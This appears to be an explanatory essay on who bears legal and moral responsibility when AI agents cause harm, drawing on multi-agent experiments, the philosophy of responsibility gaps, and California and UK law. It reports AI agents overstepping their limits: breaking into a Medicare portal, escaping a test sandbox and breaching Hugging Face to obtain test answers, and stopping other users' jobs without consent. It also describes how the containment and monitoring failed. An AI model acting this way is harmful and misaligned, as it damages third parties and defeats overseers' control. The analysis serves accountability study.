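The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification for the whole system and to make one coding agent the safety lead, with authority to change any part of the system. This brought the sepsis results back into the range of single agents for all five models. It only partly worked on the news task, where Opus 4.6 teams stayed 8 points behind. A similar arrangement with an independent ethics lead also improved consulting proposals written by teams of Opus 4.1 agents.

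Naming a safety lead takes little effort, so a deployer that doesn't do so may find it hard to argue that it took every reasonable precaution. But the experiments covered only one developer's models, and another Claude model judged from the transcripts whether agents had tested the system or deflected responsibility.

### Separate agents that share a resource

The sepsis team worked for one client, but agents that belong to different people can do harm even when each serves its own user reasonably well. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) set up 77 scenarios in which several users competed for something scarce: a computing budget, a clinic's appointments, a group order or booking, or a place in the queue for a software release. They compared a single agent acting for everyone with teams in which each user had their own agent, and tested up to five models, depending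 on the setting.

When 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget, a single Claude Opus 5 agent achieved 64% of the best possible result. Separate Opus 5 agents achieved 30% when they could message each other and 7% when they could not. In larger teams, many agents never acted. The GPT and Qwen agents stopped or cut back other users' jobs without consent an average of 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher overall, so a group could do better even though some of its members had reason to complain.

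At the clinic, every appointment was taken, so fitting in an urgent patient meant moving a routine one. When facts about the urgent patients arrived over several calls, a single GPT-5.6-sol agent handled 92.6% of those patients successfully, compared with 56.9% for separate agents. Lack of information was not the only cause. For 80% of the urgent patients that Opus 5 teams failed in these scenarios, at least one agent had all the relevant facts by the end, but nobody had booked the patient in time.

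Clearer instructions fixed most of this. After the researchers told the Opus 5 agents to insist on a same-day visit, act on facts from other callers and book before ending the call, their success rate across all the clinic scenarios rose from 70.5% to 95.3%. The single agent's rate was 84.3%, but it had not received the new instructions.

For group orders and bookings, the useful change was to the platform. Agents often confirmed the purchase before reading messages from the others. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases with a check that prevented confirmation until the agent had read its messages. The agent then honoured the user's request in 73.1% of the Opus 5 cases, compared with 45.5% in reruns without the check.

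None of the users could have made that change, because each could see only their own request and their own agent's behaviour. Whoever ran the booking system could add one check for everybody. The operator of a shared system therefore arguably shares some of the responsibility, even if it supplies no agent. But agents may also interact in places that nobody manages, where there would be no obvious person to apply these remedies.

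### From the laboratory to deployed agents

The percentages in these experiments do not predict failure rates in ordinary use. Vaid put a faulty test in every problem, Srinivasan and colleagues set goals that no agent could meet all at once, and Paliskara and colleagues never provided enough resources for every agent. A deployed team of agents may go weeks without encountering any of these conditions, and it may have human reviewers and better tests. But it may also run for months and attract real attackers.

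The comparisons between set-ups apply to real businesses better than the rates do. When the same model behaves well alone and badly in a team, the way the team is arranged must have caused the difference, and businesses also use shared records, divided tasks and automatic checks. Deployers therefore have good reason to test their whole team of agents rather than rely on the developer's tests of the model alone.

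Most evidence from deployed agents comes from incidents, usually without a count of the tasks that went well. OpenAI has come close to providing such a count. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the company reviewed billions of test and training runs, then told more than 100 organisations about security incidents involving its agents. The failure rate was presumably tiny, but with so many runs, the failures still affected many organisations.

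### The Medicare portal breach

One of those organisations was Services Australia, the government agency that runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. In the early hours of 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved both public and non-public data.

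According to OpenAI, the agent read parts of the portal's program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. The company found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records, personal information or passwords, or had deleted anything. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) calls the incident the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

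The break-in happened within about an hour, but the people affected didn't learn of it for months. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. On 10 September, 83 days after the breach, the company emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public. Staff saw the message the next afternoon and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the country's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email.

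OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry in October that the company had delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts, but had since learned that it was better to share partial information. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) also reports that OpenAI's agents had accessed data within at least five Australian government websites. Kwon agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email. An injured party that cannot discover a breach itself cannot complain, limit the damage or sue until the company responsible discloses it.

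In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and acknowledged that its models had accessed the sites without authorisation during internal training and evaluation. OpenAI had trained the model and was running the agent for its own purposes, so there was no vendor or customer to share the blame. Its staff had decided to run the agent without the usual safeguards, to wait for more facts, and to use a public inbox for the warning.

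The government ordered a rapid review. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found both the timing and the method of OpenAI's first disclosure inadequate. It also found that the government's procedures were well designed for malicious attacks but did not suit this kind of incident. One of its recommendations was that the government consider mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within a fixed time.

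On 10 November the government said it had accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports plans for an AI safety regulator that could penalise companies for refusing independent checks of their models or failing to report cyber incidents quickly. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the breach "completely unacceptable" but accepted that its direct effects were minor. He did not directly answer when asked whether OpenAI had escaped criminal charges because it had not technically broken the law.

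The review also suggested a new "failure to prevent" offence. A company could commit it by developing a model that engages in harmful conduct and failing to take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Prosecutors would then have to examine the company's precautions and would have less need to prove that anyone there had intended a break-in.

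## Can the agent itself be responsible, or can it happen that nobody is?

A "failure to prevent" offence would let prosecutors avoid the awkward question of who is to blame when an agent does something that nobody intended or expected. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that sometimes nobody is to blame. He was writing about much simpler machines, but his argument applies fairly well to today's agents.

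### The argument for a gap

Matthias starts from the usual way of assigning responsibility for machines. The operator is responsible for what a machine does while it works as its manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible if it does something else. For example, someone who burns down his house with an ordinary candle is to blame for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its maker is to blame. The manual matters because it tells the operator what to expect, which gives him control.

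Nobody can write such a manual for a machine that learns. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The lift had changed its own settings since it left the factory, and the manufacturer could not have predicted the delay. In another example, a robot pet learns to gallop because this saves battery power, and it runs into a child.

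In outline, the argument is:

- A person deserves blame for an outcome only if she had enough control over it, which includes knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose differently.
- The makers and operators of a learning machine sometimes can neither predict nor control what it does.
- The machine itself is not a fit object of blame.
- So some of the harm that such machines do is nobody's fault.

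Matthias was writing about machines that keep learning while in use, whereas the model inside an agent may stay fixed between updates. But he points out that nobody can tell by inspection what a neural network has learned, so its makers have to test it. That is true of language models too, and an agent encounters situations that no tester tried. Probably nobody at the company in IMDA's example had foreseen how the coding agent would release its fix without the head of engineering. The premise that nobody can predict the machine's behavior is therefore plausible for an agent's individual steps, but much less plausible for the general kinds of trouble that agents cause.

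### Why the machine cannot take the blame

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, asks who is responsible when a weapon that selects its own targets does something that would be a war crime if a soldier did it. The programmers may not be, because they may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong people. The more the weapon acts on what it has learned since they built it, the less its behaviour reflects their work, and Sparrow compares them to parents whose children have left home.

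The commanding officer is a more promising candidate, since an officer who orders long-range artillery fire accepts that some shells may land off target. Sparrow accepts this comparison for a merely unreliable weapon. But he thinks that if the weapon really chooses its targets, it eventually becomes unfair to hold the officer responsible for those choices.

The remaining candidate is the machine itself. Sparrow argues that holding someone morally responsible means treating them as deserving praise or blame, and therefore reward or punishment, and that punishment must make its target suffer. An army could dock a robot's wages, lock it up or destroy it, but this would be punishment only if the robot suffered in a way that people took seriously enough to feel they owed it recompense if it turned out to be innocent. Sparrow doubts that any machine will ever meet this condition.

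Courts fine companies even though a company, like an agent, cannot suffer. But a fine affects the people who own and run the company, while a recruiting agent has no owners or managers except the businesses behind it. Deleting the agent might be sensible, like recalling a faulty kettle, but it would give the rejected applicant no more reason to feel that anyone had answered for what happened to her.

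Sparrow's argument works only if the weapon's choices are independent enough to excuse the officer, yet the weapon itself cannot be held responsible for them. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, a reply in the same journal, rejects this picture of the machine as incoherent. The criticism seems fair, because if the weapon's "choices" result only from what people built and ordered, it is hard to see why they should excuse those people.

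A few writers are more willing to count the agent among those responsible. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (Burgess, 2026) assigns responsibility for a decision to whichever part of a system made it. Burgess suggests that society might come to treat an agent first as an artefact, then as a minor and eventually as a responsible individual. However, this is mainly an account of causal responsibility, and he still gives the agent's owner "the ultimate responsibility".

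### Many contributors and four gaps

Even when no learning machine is involved, there can also be nobody to blame for a harm because many people contributed to it. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands. Helen Nissenbaum applied it to computers in 1996, using the example of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The causes included software errors, missing hardware safeguards and a poor response to early reports, and no single person was responsible for all of them.

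Often in such cases several people are each partly at fault, but none of them admits it and outsiders cannot tell who did what. Occasionally everyone acted reasonably on what they knew, and the harm came only from the combination of their actions. The supermarket's rejected applicant could be in either position. Each party's own part looked harmless: the developer's model slightly favoured unbroken careers, the vendor told the agent to value stability, the supermarket set a strict threshold, and the manager asked for people likely to stay.

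Whether that excuses them depends on what they should have asked about the other parts. A vendor of hiring software should have asked how employers would use the scores, so it has a weaker excuse than the manager.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that this problem predates AI, but that AI makes it worse by adding contributors and making what they produce together harder to explain. They also think Matthias addressed only one of at least four responsibility gaps.

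| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who can fairly take the blame | Several companies helped to build a self-driving car, and none could have predicted the crash |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their decisions to one another | A doctor cannot tell a patient why the software produced a diagnosis |
| Public accountability | Officials who can justify a decision to the public | A contractor will not disclose why its system made mistakes over welfare benefits |
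| Active responsibility | People who recognise a duty to prevent harm and are able and willing to act on it | A manager thinks only about the product's technical benefits |

The distinctions are useful because different gaps need different remedies. For instance, better explanations might help the doctor and patient without making anyone more blameworthy. A gap in active responsibility can arise even when the system is perfectly predictable, as when an employer neglects to test its hiring tool for bias.

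### Is releasing an unpredictable agent a choice?

The most direct reply to Matthias is that, although nobody could foresee the agent's particular act, blame doesn't require anyone to have foreseen it or controlled the outcome. Someone chose to release or use a system they knew was unpredictable, and their full control over the decision to take that risk can be enough for blame.

Suppose tests show that the recruiting agent makes a serious mistake on one application in 1,000. The supermarket cannot know which applicants will be affected, but with 10,000 applications it should expect about ten mistakes. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of none is 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000, so the supermarket can't claim it had no idea anyone would be wrongly rejected.

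In a footnote, Matthias dismisses statistical predictions because knowing that 97% of lifts work almost optimally does not guarantee that a given lift will. That is true, but someone can deserve blame for a policy without knowing who its victims will be. In another footnote, he concedes that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling adaptive lifts without properly advertising the dangers. He calls this "a different point", but it is close to what many victims would care about.

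California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has made a similar argument in court. In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* rejects talk of "rogue" AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI chose to use a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. Bonta treats the models' unpredictability as a reason OpenAI should have taken more care, whereas Matthias argues that a machine's unpredictability excuses its maker. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI has acknowledged that its models bypassed the controls meant to isolate them, and says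 it is strengthening its safeguards. The court has not yet ruled on the allegations.

The reply doesn't work where taking the risk was justified. Suppose the recruiting agent makes fewer mistakes than the managers it replaced, the supermarket tests it regularly, and a person promptly reviews every complaint. Its mistakes will still harm some applicants, and perhaps nobody will have done anything wrong. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, whose 2016 argument Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, find this acceptable. Bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions, and society tolerates this. They would likewise allow AI if it reduces the total risk, keeps the risk to each person as small as possible, and fails no more often than current technology makes unavoidable.

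Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps in blame are acceptable, but object that this argument comes close to assuming what it needs to prove. Engineers know roughly what reasonable care means for a bridge, but what it means for AI is still disputed. They are right that the standard is unsettled. That is a reason to work one out, but it doesn't show that nobody can be at fault in the meantime. A vendor that never tested its hiring agent for bias, for example, would fall below any plausible standard.

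Matthias himself accepts that ordinary accidents can be nobody's fault. He would not blame a technician on Earth who loses a Mars rover down a hole because of a sandstorm and a 20-minute signal delay. Sparrow accepts that accidents happen in war, but objects to weapons that would typically leave nobody responsible. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how common blameless harm will be. It need not become typical if businesses can reduce it by testing their agents and limiting what the agents may do.

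### Taking responsibility in advance, and paying without blame

People can also take on responsibility before any harm occurs. The head of recruitment could agree to explain the agent's decisions, correct its mistakes and apologise to the people affected. On this view, blame requires control, but someone can be responsible for a harm that nobody is to blame for, because they have already agreed to answer for it.

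Having an employee agree in advance to answer for an agent would deal with much of what Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call moral accountability. It may also meet part of Sparrow's concern, since he thinks grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible for a death and what their reasons were. But agreeing to answer for an agent does not make someone guilty of what it does, so the gap in blame remains. The promise also means little unless the employee has the authority to change or stop the agent. Otherwise, the company may only have chosen in advance who will take the blame.

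Compensation is the easiest part of the problem to separate from blame. Matthias mostly discusses moral and legal responsibility together, and concludes that manufacturers and operators are neither morally responsible nor liable for what they could not predict. The conclusion about liability does not follow, because strict liability does not depend on fault. Matthias himself mentions insurance and taxation as ways to spread the cost of accidents that nobody is to blame for.

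This reply is convincing as far as money goes, but Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn against "legal solutionism", the belief that new liability rules would be enough by themselves. A vendor might pay each claim as a cost of doing business and never look for the cause. Having to pay gives it some reason to prevent mistakes, but only if the victims discover they have a claim.

Only a fairly narrow part of Matthias's argument holds. An agent can do harm of a kind that nobody could reasonably have foreseen, even though everyone involved took proper care. In that case nobody is to blame, but someone may still owe the victim an explanation or compensation.

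### Making the agent a legal person

If the law made agents themselves liable, there would always be a defendant. In May 2016 a committee of the European Parliament suggested that the most sophisticated autonomous robots might become "electronic persons", required to compensate for any damage they caused. In February 2017 the full Parliament asked the European Commission to consider the idea as a long-term option. The Commission never proposed it, and by October 2020 the Parliament held that AI systems have neither legal personality nor human conscience.

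Legal personality does not depend on having a mind, since companies have it. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) therefore ask which rights and duties it would be useful to give an AI, whether or not it is conscious or rational. They regard personhood as a bundle of obligations that a society can separate, so an agent could, for example, be subject to penalties without having the right to vote. For this to work, the agent would need what they call an address, such as an entry in a register, so that people could identify it and bring a claim against it.

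Leibo and colleagues take maritime law as their model. It lets a claimant sue a ship itself, because a ship can do enormous damage while its owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies. If the owner does not defend the case and pay, a court can have the ship seized and sold. Leibo and colleagues imagine an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it then harmed someone, a court could seize its operating funds or "arrest" its software.

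The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a ship is valuable and unique, and its owner usually wants it back. The vendor could start another copy of the supermarket's recruiting agent within minutes, and the agent owns nothing, so an order for it to pay the applicant £10,000 would be worthless to her. Making the agent an extra defendant would not harm her if she could still sue the supermarket and the vendor. But if the agent became liable in their place, she would be much worse off, and the companies would have a cheap way to avoid paying.

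People have used companies to shield themselves from liability. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a New York taxi had run over a pedestrian. The taxi belonged to a company with two cabs and only the minimum insurance, one of ten such companies linked to the same man. New York's highest court held that the pedestrian had not alleged enough to make the man personally liable, but let the pedestrian amend the claim. An agent with legal personality and no money could protect its owner just as well. Lawmakers could require every agent to hold capital or insurance, but they could require the same of its owner without creating a new kind of legal person.

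The case for personhood is stronger when an AI system has no owner to sue. Farrar (2026), in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, describes a framework from three Harvard researchers that borrows from medieval English animal law. It sorts AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether anyone is accountable for them. A dangerous system with an owner is like a pit bull, which the law can regulate through its owner, and a dangerous system without an owner is like a wolf. Farrar presents the attack on Hugging Face as one version of the wolf scenario, but the agents in that attack belonged to OpenAI, which California has sued.

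An agent that truly had no owner would be a serious problem. A judgment against it would compensate people only if it had money that a court could reach. A judgment against an agent would not help the applicant, who can choose which of three companies to sue.

### What California's AB 316 rules out

California's approach is the opposite of granting AI personhood. *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, applies to defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm. They may not argue in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

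The act defines AI broadly, as machine-based systems with varying levels of autonomy that infer from their input how to produce outputs that can affect physical or virtual surroundings. The recruiting agent would easily qualify. If the supermarket were in California, the act would apply to the developer that trained the model, the vendor that built the agent, and the supermarket and probably the manager, since they used it. A firm that only resold the agent might not be covered.

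Defendants had rarely tried the argument. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses, in *AB 316* (2025), knew of nobody who had succeeded with it and gave one example of a failure. Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement fare after his trip, and the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia disagreed and ordered the airline to pay $812.02. The law firm Baker Botts thinks AB 316 only makes explicit what courts would probably have decided anyway.

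The act does not affect other defences, and it expressly still allows evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of "any other person or entity". The table shows how this might work if the applicant sued the vendor for negligence.

| The vendor's argument | Under AB 316 |
|---|---|
| The agent rejected her by its own decision, so the vendor did not cause the harm | Barred |
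| She lacked a licence that the job required, so she would have lost out anyway | Allowed |
| No careful company could have foreseen that the agent would mark down career breaks | Allowed |
| The supermarket was at fault because it removed human review | Allowed |

The Senate added these exceptions for other defences and comparative fault late in the bill's passage, in September 2025. TechNet, a trade group for technology companies, and the California Chamber of Commerce had objected that courts might exclude any evidence about how an AI system behaved. TechNet also feared that the bill would in effect create strict liability. With the exceptions in place, that fear looks overstated, because the act gives nobody a new right to sue and the applicant would still have to prove every part of her claim.

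The change matters most when a careless company blames its system's unexpected behavior for the harm. The California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), an analysis written for lawmakers, gives the example of a company that skips safety tests on navigation software for self-driving cars. A car meets an unmarked road closure, accelerates and badly injures a pedestrian. Without the act, the company might have argued that the software's decision to accelerate was an independent cause that broke the link between the missing tests and the injury. Under the act, the pedestrian can win by proving the flaws in testing or design, even if the software made that decision autonomously.

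A vendor is barred from arguing that the agent acted by itself, but it can argue that nobody could have predicted what the agent would do. These defences may be hard to tell apart, because a vendor would probably use the same logs to support either one. Judges will have to decide when a defence about foreseeability is really the barred argument reworded.

The act also does not guarantee that someone will pay. If the vendor, the supermarket and the developer all took reasonable care, and none of them could have foreseen the problem, the applicant would lose a negligence claim against any of them, as she would have before 2026.

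## When is a developer at fault for what its agent did?

A developer in California can no longer blame its agent, but a claimant still has to prove that the developer did something wrong. A claimant who has no contract with the developer usually has to prove negligence, which means showing that the developer owed a duty of care, failed to meet it, and caused a foreseeable loss as a result. A disastrous outcome does not prove all of this by itself, so the claimant normally has to point to a particular lapse, such as a test the developer skipped or a warning it ignored.

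### Duty and foreseeable harm

A duty of care is a legal obligation to avoid carelessly harming certain people, as drivers must avoid harming other road users. Courts readily find a duty where carelessness injures someone or damages property. They are much more reluctant where the claimant has lost only money, partly because one mistake can cost thousands of strangers money. For such losses, English courts usually require that the defendant had taken on responsibility towards the claimant. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), California's highest court likewise refused to let local businesses recover income they had lost after a huge gas leak drove residents away.

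This matters for agents because much of the harm they do is financial. A patient injured by a medical agent's mistake has a good chance of establishing a duty of care. The supermarket's rejected applicant has lost wages she might have earned, and she never dealt with the company that trained the model. Her negligence claim against that company would probably fail at this first step, however careless the company had been. Discrimination law is more promising for her, partly because it does not require a duty of care.

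Harm counts as foreseeable if the developer could have anticipated that kind of harm, even if the exact sequence of events came as a surprise. If a builder leaves a trench uncovered overnight, an injury is foreseeable even though nobody could have predicted who would fall in.

### How much care is enough?

The best-known answer comes from the American judge Learned Hand. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a barge had broken loose in New York Harbor and sunk with its cargo while its attendant was ashore. Hand compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of the accident (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Skipping the precaution is negligent if B < P × L.

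Most safeguards reduce a risk without removing it, so the useful comparison is between a safeguard's cost and the expected harm it prevents. Suppose a safeguard costs $2 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $100 million harm from 5% to 1%. Expected harm falls from $5 million a year to $1 million, a reduction worth twice the safeguard's cost, so leaving it out is careless. A developer could reasonably omit a second safeguard that also cost $2 million a year but cut the remaining chance only from 1% to 0.5%, because it would reduce expected harm by just $500,000 a year.

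The answer depends heavily on the first probability. In each row of the table, the safeguard costs $2 million and cuts the risk of a $100 million harm by four-fifths.

| Yearly chance without the safeguard | Yearly chance with it | Expected harm avoided | Careless to leave it out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | $4 million | Yes |
| 2.5% | 0.5% | $2 million | Borderline |
| 1% | 0.2% | $0.8 million | No |

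A developer could not easily tell from experience which row it was in. It would have a 60% chance of avoiding the disaster for ten years if the yearly risk were 5%, and a 90% chance if the risk were 1%. A clean record would therefore be weak evidence of safety, and no company has run today's agents for ten years.

Laboratory tests help estimate the probability of harm, but the result can change greatly with the set-up, as it did in Vaid's experiments. OpenAI's technical report on the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face describes experiments that measured how often agents compromised systems outside their task. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when the agents ran with the instructions and surrounding software of OpenAI's public products. Agents were also more likely to probe their test environment when they had longer to work on a problem. Developers replace their models every few months,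 so test results soon go out of date. The size of the loss is also uncertain, since the same failure could expose a few files or stop a service that thousands of businesses use.

Even so, the formula gives clear answers when a precaution costs very little. Against a $100 million harm, a safeguard that costs $20,000 a year pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of that harm by 0.02 percentage points. Reading a security alert properly, or stopping a test for a day, may cost no more than that. Courts rarely do this arithmetic, though. English judges weigh the likelihood and seriousness of harm against the cost of precautions without using a formula, and American judges usually tell juries only to ask what a reasonable person would have done.

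### The UK taskforce on negligence

English courts have decided very few cases about harm from AI. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, which Lavy, Munden and colleagues drafted in consultation with eight other specialists. The statement is not binding, but courts and lawyers have often cited the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and digital securities, according to *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* by Burges Salmon, a law firm whose head of AI advisory was one of the eight. The 2026 statement covers only harm that nobody set out to cause, and leaves out data protection and public authorities' use of AI.

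SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT) found "no conceptual reason" to treat negligence as unsuited to AI. The taskforce defines AI as "a technology that is autonomous", so treating autonomy as an excuse would excuse everyone who makes or uses AI.

Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes the taskforce's central conclusion that the developer, the deployer or both are highly likely to be liable for harm from an AI's autonomous acts, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". Liability depends largely on what the system can do, how autonomous it is, and how closely someone supervised it or should have.

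The taskforce is more lenient toward developers when a criminal misuses a model. It thinks a developer is unlikely to be liable unless the AI was obviously dangerous, or the developer could and should have prevented the misuse but didn't. This difference makes sense because a criminal's deliberate choice comes between the developer's work and the victim's loss, whereas nobody else makes such a choice when an agent acts by itself.

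The taskforce's exception for unforeseeable acts is harder to apply. Suppose a coding agent misreads a note about old backups and deletes a customer's live database. The developer would describe the event narrowly and say nobody could have predicted that the agent would misread such an oddly worded note. The customer would call it entirely predictable that an agent might delete data it had permission to delete. The words "of the kind" favour the customer, but they don't specify how broad the kind should be. Earlier incidents, published research and the developer's own test results would all help a court decide. A developer couldn't escape fault by refusing to test, because what it should have known counts as well as what it knew.

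Pinsent Masons reads the statement as meaning that the more an AI system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable, but that may be too simple. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* reports that the taskforce itself concedes that courts may find it difficult to hold AI providers liable at higher levels of autonomy without developing the existing law. As agents become more autonomous, it becomes easier to predict that something will go wrong but harder to predict what. Greater autonomy will therefore lead courts to find liability more often if they ask only whether the developer could have predicted a broad kind of harm, and less often if they require a specific prediction.

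### General-purpose models and narrow products

The taskforce expects the maker of a narrow product to owe a duty of care more often than the maker of a general-purpose model. It gives the example of a tool that helps radiologists review scans. The developer of this tool may owe patients a duty if it knew, or should have known, that errors were likely, that radiologists would struggle to spot them, and that the errors would cause harm. The product has one use, so the developer can work out who will rely on it and test it for that use.

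A general-purpose model has too many possible uses for its developer to foresee them all. The taskforce thinks the developer is unlikely to owe a duty for harm from uses that were unforeseeable or that someone else failed to test properly. In the supermarket example, the vendor knows that its agent will assess job applicants, while the company that trained the model may know only that customers build many things with it.

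The distinction depends on whether the developer could foresee how its model would be used, so it should weaken as particular uses become common. A developer that advertises its model for recruitment, or publishes tests of how well it screens résumés, could hardly call recruitment an unforeseeable use. Likewise, a developer that gives its model tools for running commands and browsing the web could hardly call those uses unforeseeable.

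The taskforce compares the developer of a general-purpose system that is misused to a knife manufacturer, which knows that some buyers will commit violent crimes. A&O Shearman doubts the comparison, because a misused AI model could do far more widespread damage than a knife. English law sometimes imposes a duty on someone who creates a "source of danger" that others could misuse. The taskforce says it is "not impossible" that this duty could apply to a developer that releases a model without suitable safeguards, but expects such cases to be rare.

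As a result, vendors can end up in what A&O Shearman calls the "squeezed middle", where they face claims from below but may not be able to pass the cost up to the model's developer. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights says in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that large technology companies have far too much freedom to pass liability on to deployers, who often have fewer resources and are not best placed to identify risks. The committee wants responsibility to rest with whoever is best able to prevent the harm.

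The committee's objection is persuasive for faults that come from training, which only the developer can correct. It is weaker for faults that come from how a business arranged its agents, such as the shared acceptance rule in Vaid's experiments. OpenAI was running its own agents in July 2026, as in the Medicare breach, so it had nobody to pass liability on to.

### The Hugging Face breach as a question of fault

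During a test of how well they could find and exploit security weaknesses, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the test's answers. Two models took part, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent. The research model did most of the damage. The agents copied four private code repositories and obtained passwords or similar credentials, along with some internal data.

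OpenAI's technical report gives the following dates, all in 2026.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent in a training run tries to get around a block on internet access, and fails |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through an internal service. Around this time, an OpenAI team notices some forbidden access |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to agents in a cybersecurity test. They advise that the test need not stop |
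| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that someone has gained administrator-level control of the service, and take it offline |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume after staff block the known weaknesses |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a security incident |
| 19–20 July | After a new alert, OpenAI connects its agents to the incident, tells Hugging Face and stops the test |
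| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role publicly |

OpenAI's public products include filters that block dangerous requests about hacking, and instructions for the model to stay within its task. OpenAI also offers a review system in which a second model checks risky actions. The agents in the test had none of these protections. OpenAI had a good reason for turning off the filters, since a developer that only tests a restricted model won't learn what it could do if someone got around the restrictions. But without these protections, outsiders' safety depended almost entirely on the containment of the test environment and on staff watching for a breakout. A careful developer would have strengthened both to compensate.

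The early warnings are only moderate evidence of carelessness. The attempt on 8 May failed, and it was one of a very large number of training runs. OpenAI pieced together much of the history afterwards, so the table makes the pattern look more obvious than it would have been at the time. But OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

The decision to let the test continue on 27 June is harder to defend, because staff had already connected the suspicious activity to the agents. The restart on 7 July is harder still to defend, because two days earlier staff had found that someone controlled a service meant to help contain the agents. As an invented example, suppose another week's pause would have cost $2 million and a break-in at another company would cause $100 million of harm. The pause would have been worthwhile if it lowered the chance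 of a break-in by at least 2 percentage points. After the discovery on 5 July, it would be hard to argue that the risk was too small to justify a pause.

OpenAI's best defense is that it did respond, by removing shared credentials, blocking the weaknesses it had found and reporting the flaw to the supplier. The agents then used a different weakness that nobody had known about. OpenAI describes the incident as a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", which included impossible tasks. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another.

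This answer is weaker because OpenAI was testing whether the agents could find and exploit security weaknesses, and it gave a highly persistent model a long time to try. OpenAI could have expected them to find a weakness, though it could not have known which one. An act of that kind therefore seems foreseeable under the taskforce's test.

OpenAI also says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand that the agents were communicating or why it mattered. This might excuse those leaders personally, but it does much less to excuse the company, because reasonable care includes making sure that important warnings reach the people who can act on them.

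A claimant would then have to show that better care would have prevented the break-in. OpenAI reports that it now has software that reads its agents' written reasoning during training and testing, and that this software would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It had used similar monitoring before July, but mainly on agents that wrote code for its own staff. California courts do not generally accept a later safety improvement as proof of earlier negligence, so a claimant would do better to point out that the method already existed.

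OpenAI's delay in detection is a separate lapse. It took nine days after the first break-in to discover that its agents were probably responsible. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the incident, but as a customer worried about its own data. Faster detection after 11 July could have limited the damage but not prevented the first intrusion.

Even with good evidence that OpenAI was careless, Hugging Face might struggle to win damages for negligence. If its main loss was the cost of investigating the attack and rebuilding its systems, OpenAI could argue that the loss was purely financial and that it owed no duty to prevent such a loss.

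### California's lawsuit

California Attorney General Rob Bonta's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026, relies on other grounds. The state's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI violated this law by misleading the public about its safeguards and by developing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. He also alleges a public nuisance, meaning conduct that unreasonably interferes with the safety or rights of the community. California has previously used public nuisance law against products with widespread effects, including lead paint.

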